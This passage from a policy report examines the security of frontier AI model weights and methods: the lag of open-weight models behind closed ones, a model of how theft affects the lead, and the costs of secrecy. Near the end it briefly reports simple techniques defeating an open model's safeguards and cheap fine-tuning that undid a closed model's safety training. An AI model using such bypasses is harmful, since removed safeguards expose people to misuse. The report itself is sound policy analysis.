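| Government-owned secure sites | Mostly taxpayers | Two to three years for pilots, longer at full scale | Projects that move there | Yes, if the research moves there as well as the weights |

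Warnings and test attacks are the best place to start, because the government already has the people to do this work and could begin with a handful of labs. The results would also show which protections deserve a subsidy. A legal requirement is more likely than a tax credit to get labs to build expensive defences against foreign states, because it would apply even to labs that don't need the Pentagon's money and would slow down their American competitors too.

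## How much of a lead can security preserve, and at what cost?

In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on general tests. The gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a rough guide to the lead that American secrecy could protect.

### The gap between released models

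*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open-weight model to when the open model's weights were released, using an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

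Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure comes from a separate index that combines hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in mid-October. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

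In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from long attacks on simulated networks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that on three new networks, Moonshot's model matched one that Anthropic had released in June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

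Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend heavily on the tests used. In Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, counting from GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* used other tests and found no open-weight match for GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3, seven months after GPT-4o's release. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions on those tests can end up in the training text, so private tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

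All these figures compare released models, but a thief inside a lab could take an unreleased one. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, two months before releasing Fable 5 to the public. Adding two to six months to Raschka's figure gives a lead of five to nine months. But Chinese companies also hold models back. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October, before publishing the weights, and must have finished training it even earlier. The true gap is probably more than three months, but nobody outside the labs knows how much more.

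### How rivals catch up without stealing

A rival can discover a method independently, read about it in a paper, hire someone who knows it, or work it out from a product. Better security hardly affects independent discovery or reverse engineering, and it can only partly limit what employees take with them to a rival.

Reasoning models are the best-documented case. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online that November, and *Reasoning Revealed*, a news article from the time, rated it comparable to o1-preview. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the full R1, which performed comparably to the full o1, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). OpenAI therefore had the only such model on the market for about ten weeks, and a downloadable model comparable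 to the full o1 was available just over four months after o1-preview.

By selling o1, OpenAI showed rivals that its approach worked, and reinforcement learning was an obvious way to train such a model. *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* points out that imitation is always easier than going first.

DeepSeek told its paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. American security agencies later alleged that DeepSeek had distilled American models. Outsiders can't tell which claim is right because DeepSeek has not published its training data, but other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggest that its training method could have worked well enough without copied examples.

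Four months is a poor estimate of how long a typical secret lasts. The count starts when OpenAI released the model, but the press was reporting an OpenAI advance in reasoning by November 2023, so the company may have had the idea to itself for about a year. The famous cases also involve advances that customers could notice. A better learning-rate formula or data recipe is hard to detect in a product and might stay exclusive for years without anyone outside the company knowing about it.

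Researchers also disagree about how far secrecy holds rivals back. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which models innovation races, finds that people who can see the current best solution can make small improvements to it, while everyone else has to beat a solution they can't see. Secrecy then helps whoever is ahead but slows the field as a whole. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that news of advances leaks quickly, that researchers have reproduced advances from very little information, and that governments should restrict ideas only in extremely narrow and dangerous areas.

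### How much of the gap depends on theft?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race in which the follower starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month as knowledge spreads from the leader. If both sides do research at a constant speed, the gap G changes at the rate

dG/dt = v − r − δG

Here v is the leader's speed, r is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the fraction of the gap that spreading knowledge closes each month. The gap stops changing when it reaches

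G = (v − r) / δ

Suppose that each month the leader makes one month of progress, the follower makes 0.6 months of progress through its own research, and the spread of knowledge closes a tenth of the gap between them. The gap settles at four months (0.4 / 0.1). If a quarter of that spread is theft and perfect security stops it, δ, the fraction of the gap closed each month, falls to 0.075 and the gap eventually rises to 5.3 months. It widens slowly, by only about three and a half weeks in the first year.

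If the security measures also slow the leader's research by 10 per cent, the gap returns to four months (0.3 / 0.075), so the measures gain nothing. But if theft accounts for half of what rivals learn, the gap grows to six months even with the slowdown. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the most important one, theft's share of what rivals learn.

In this model, secrecy makes a rival reach a given ability later but doesn't stop it from getting there. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* similarly concludes that developers with small budgets eventually catch up, as long as the field shares some of its progress.

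### What a few months can buy

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use that time with its limited release of Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, the researchers judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was also strong at building complete attacks.

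The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that restricted access works. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Still, if someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April and posted the weights online, defenders would have lost all five months.

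The months of lead that security preserves are worth more against criminals than against China. A large Chinese company can build a comparable model itself within months, while a criminal group can't train a frontier model and has to steal one or wait for an open release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore recommends enough security to stop well-funded terrorist organisations and insiders who want to release weights for ideological reasons, but calls it implausible to keep out the most capable states. It argues that the public release of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than its theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can take it back.

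That is a good argument for protecting weights up to about SL3 on RAND's scale, but a much weaker one for protecting methods, because a criminal group without a large cluster could do little with most of them. The case for guarding methods depends mainly on competition with China, in which even a short lead could grow if the leader's models speed up its research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a rival that catches up can also overtake the leader more easily later.

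### What secrecy costs

Besides slowing research inside a company, strict security could drive away researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these researchers would send many of them abroad, some to rivals. In the example above, if their departure cut the leader's speed from 1 to 0.95 and raised the follower's from 0.6 to 0.65, it would cancel the whole gain from stopping theft.

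A company could limit the damage by vetting only the few people who work on its most valuable methods. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that keeping everyone else under the current rules is risky, because officials in a rival country could press a researcher visiting family there to reveal secrets before letting them leave. Vetting based on access is easier to defend than a ban based on nationality, though it would still shut some people out of work they are good at.

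Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to see what a company has built. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews that covered whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected internal use were more likely to worry about oversight. One called internal use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information."

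A company can protect a model's weights and still disclose its test results, and it can let vetted outsiders examine the model on company premises. But the company then chooses the examiners, unless a law gives someone else that power. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. AISI relies on open-weight models for part of its work on how to make models transparent, and it can't study a closed model that way without the developer's help.

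The history of computer security offers some reassurance about openness. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts how companies long resisted disclosure, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. Disclosure grew anyway and does not appear to have seriously harmed the industry. The comparison works better for safety tests and descriptions of defences than for weights, because a company can fix a published flaw but can't recall a model once its weights are out.

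Closed models also leave more power with the few companies and countries that own large clusters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with AI chips. For most other countries, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign provider. Gomes argues that if Western governments restrict access without offering an alternative, users will move to unapproved tools or to providers outside Western rules. This argument applies much more to restricting open-weight models than to preventing theft, because a company can secure its newest model and still publish an older one.

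Strict secrecy could also make the race more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival lasting dominance, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Moving an AI workforce to an isolated site could look like preparation for such a project. But weak security is dangerous too, because a lab that expects its weights and secrets to be stolen has little reason to slow down for safety tests. A lab with a secure six-month lead could spend two months on tests and still be ahead, provided its American competitors didn't overtake it in that time.

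### Locking up models while others give them away

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (June 2026) argued that open-weight models had caught up enough to make the dispute over access to Anthropic's strongest model pointless. This was premature. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model for hacking, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But by September, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3's abilities in much the same terms as Mythos Preview's.

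Uren was right that nobody can keep any particular ability exclusive for long, but the best models kept improving. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. By October, GLM-5.3 had reached 160 and the best closed models 171. Guarding a model makes sense until a free one is equally good, and the European code of practice already exempts weaker models from its security commitments.

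Freely downloadable models lack some protections that a company can keep on its own servers. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Closed models have weaknesses too. Gomes cites a study in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through OpenAI's customisation service. But OpenAI can close that service or ban the customer, while a developer can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.

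Some go further and argue that the United States would gain more from openness than from secrecy. One reason is that users tend to adopt whatever is cheap and available. Fedasiuk reports that Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI workloads, and that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang thinks American companies should "absolutely" use them where they beat American models on price. If the United States offers nothing comparable, foreign developers may build their products around Chinese models.

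Open release is particularly useful to companies short of chips. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware. American companies have far more chips and can sell access instead, so they gain less from giving weights away. They also need the income. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that future investment depends on real revenue.

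A better argument for openness is that if everyone publishes their methods, the country with the most chips can test and scale up everyone's ideas and keep its advantage in compute without paying for secrecy. It can also watch its rivals more easily. Gupta and colleagues, who identified Tencent's chips from its public code, want the US government to keep monitoring Chinese papers, code and weights. If China stopped its labs from publishing in response to American secrecy, that source of information would disappear.

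The weakness of this argument is that sharing need not be mutual. A Chinese company could use published American methods and keep its own best ones secret, and the United States would have given up its lead in methods for nothing. An American lab can avoid much of this by publishing methods only once rivals have them and keeping newer ones secret for as long as it can. It could also release models that trail the frontier by six months, as Ergo does, unless the models are themselves dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

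### What would settle the argument

An AI version of Livermore's Nth Country Experiment would test how quickly researchers without access to a lab's secret method could rediscover it. The result would support stronger protection if rediscovery was slow and the critics if it was quick. Dated experiment records from Chinese labs could provide the same kind of evidence after the fact by showing whether the labs had found a method before or after a suspected leak.

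The gap itself is weaker evidence. The case for secrecy would be stronger if several American labs tightened their security and the gap on private tests then widened while China's access to chips stayed the same. It would be weaker if the gap stayed at four to seven months. But closed labs might pull ahead for other reasons. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that they could train directly on feedback from their users, which a rival without those users couldn't copy even if it knew the method.

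Companies could measure the drawbacks more easily. They know how many experiments their teams complete, how many foreign researchers decline job offers and how long outside testers wait for access. If these figures barely changed after a lab adopted ISL3, critics would have less reason to oppose it. If they got much worse, that would count against strict security even if it stopped some theft. The most useful measure of the defensive benefit would be what share of the flaws found with restricted models had been patched by users before an equally capable open-weight model appeared.
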